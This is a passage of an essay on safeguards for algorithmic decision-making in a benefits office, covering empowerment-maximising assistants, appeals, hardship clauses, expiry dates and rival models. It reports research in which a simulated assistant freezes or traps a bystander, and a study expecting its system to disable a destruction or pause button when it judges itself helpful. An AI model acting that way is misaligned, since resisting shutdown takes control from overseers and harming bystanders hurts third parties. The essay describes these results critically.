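Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant helping one user on a small grid shared with a moving bystander. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

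When the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. When it tried to infer the user's goal instead, she lost empowerment in 49% to 96%. The rate was highest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for a few moments, which it did when she got near the user. In other layouts, it left her trapped in a corner because freeing her didn't help the user.

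The researchers then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This helped the bystander in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed her, and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did worse. These are tiny artificial worlds, so the percentages don't predict how often real assistants cause such harm. Real assistants could still cause it, though. For example, if a charity gave its clients software that booked every available appointment at the benefits office, other debtors would wait longer.

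Heitzig and Potham try to protect people with few options by designing their system to keep down a sum to which each person contributes 2<sup>−power</sup>. If the woman's power drops from 1 bit to 0, she loses her last choice between two goals, and her contribution rises from 0.5 to 1. Another person who has at least 1 bit contributes at most 0.5, so no gain for that person alone can make up for her loss. But if three other people each go from 1 bit to 2, their contributions fall by 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total, which is more than her increase of 0.5. The system would then take away her last choice to benefit them. An office that wanted to guarantee her right to appeal would have to make it a fixed rule rather than a term in the sum.

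Heitzig and Potham tested a simple version in a grid with one person and a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the person's way. In other situations, they expect the system to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, which is useful. More worryingly, they also expect it to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people were very unlikely to press the button. It might also disable its pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Heitzig and Potham want independent experts to look for flaws in the whole approach.

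For now, an office would do better to use these measures as a check than as a program's objective. Before the office changes its website or software, a policy officer and someone from a debtors' charity could list what a debtor can bring about by herself, then see which of those things the change would remove. This might take a day or two. But the check would cover only the options people choose between. Sweeting's "more choices" refers to acts of choosing, and a debtor's options could increase every year without anyone reconsidering how the office counts her income.

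### Contestation and hardship clauses

A claimant who contests a decision usually argues that the office got her case wrong. To change the framework, someone must also be able to contest the rule behind the decision. That person needs to know the rule and be able to reach someone with the power to suspend it. Under Robodebt, even a successful appeal left income averaging in place for everyone else.

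A challenge to the rule can be much faster, as it was with England's school grades in 2020. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested against the method, and the government abandoned the algorithm within days. It helped that the students all got their results on the same morning. Debtors get their letters at different times and rarely know each other, so the office would have to connect their complaints for them.

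The system could record which rule each complaint concerns and send that rule to an independent panel after, say, twenty complaints. If 200 debtors contest their debts and each case takes two hours, officials spend 400 hours, or about 53 working days. A panel that examined the shared problem once might need only a week or two, and its finding would also help people who never complained.

A hardship clause lets an official depart from a rule that would be too harsh in a particular case. The debtor or a member of staff has to raise the problem, and an official with enough authority has to decide. A reasonable guess is that each request takes half an hour, but officials may need longer for the worst cases. The Dutch parliament added its clause too late to help most of the parents in the childcare-benefits scandal. A clause is also of little use if managers treat every use of it as a failure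 to follow the rules.

Officials should record why they use the clause. If forty debtors get relief in a year because the same deadline falls before they can get their payslips, the office should change the deadline. Otherwise, debtors who don't know to ask for relief will keep missing the deadline.

### Expiry dates and published thresholds

An expiry date makes a rule or a model lapse unless someone renews it. Parliament would renew a rule, and a named senior official could renew a model. Either would need a record of errors, complaints and hardship requests, and a check against current law. Renewing a model might take a few people several weeks every two or three years.

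The US Congress put expiry dates on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals. An expiry date forces a vote, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their mind. The 2015 deadline also gave opponents of the mass collection of phone records a chance to end it.

Expiry dates alone would be too slow for some problems. Australian software, for example, went on cancelling jobseekers' payments after the law had changed. A model should also expire whenever the law behind it changes. Somebody must decide beforehand what happens if nobody renews it in time. A program that collects debts can stop, but one that pays benefits should keep paying while officials catch up, so that claimants don't suffer because of the office's delay.

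Publishing a threshold takes hardly any staff time, and it lets citizens argue about how the office weighs wrong waivers against wrong refusals. The office should also publish what the score predicts, so that outsiders can check the proxy. But if it published a threshold for fraud checks, people who want to cheat could stay just below it. For fraud checks, the office could give the details to an auditor and publish only the error rates.

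### Rival models

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, wants people to be able to challenge how a model describes them. She argues that privacy should protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about a person. Any model turns a person into data in one of many possible ways, and the result can then shape how others treat them. Hildebrandt would keep machine learning but make it "agonistic", so that the people affected can help design a model and challenge it with other ways of modelling the same person.

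In the benefits office, a second team could build a rival to the hardship program. The team would use the same files but choose its own target and categories, perhaps with help from debtors or a charity. If the office's program predicted missed repayments, the rival might predict evictions or skipped medical care, and so might flag the woman who keeps up her repayments by skipping meals. The two programs would measure different things, whereas the ensemble only varies the weights on measurements that everybody has accepted.

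The hospital study suggests what people could learn from a rival, although its researchers weren't testing Hildebrandt's proposal. Anyone who saw how much the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group depended on the target would want to know why the algorithm predicted costs.

A rival is the most expensive of these measures. The second team might need several months, and the office would have to give outsiders access to sensitive files under strict conditions. Officials would also have to read the cases on which the programs disagreed. Reading 600 such cases at half an hour each would take another 40 working days. The office could save money by running the rival on a sample once a year, or only when a model was about to expire.

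Two programs can also give the same results because their data has the same gap. If both were trained on debtors who had asked for a waiver, neither would have much information about people who were too ill to ask. The second team should therefore be free to collect new information, for example by visiting a hundred debtors who never answered the office's letters. If the programs then give different results about who is in hardship, a third program can't settle which of them measures the right thing. The office would have to put that question to the minister or to parliament, and explain which debtors each choice would leave out.
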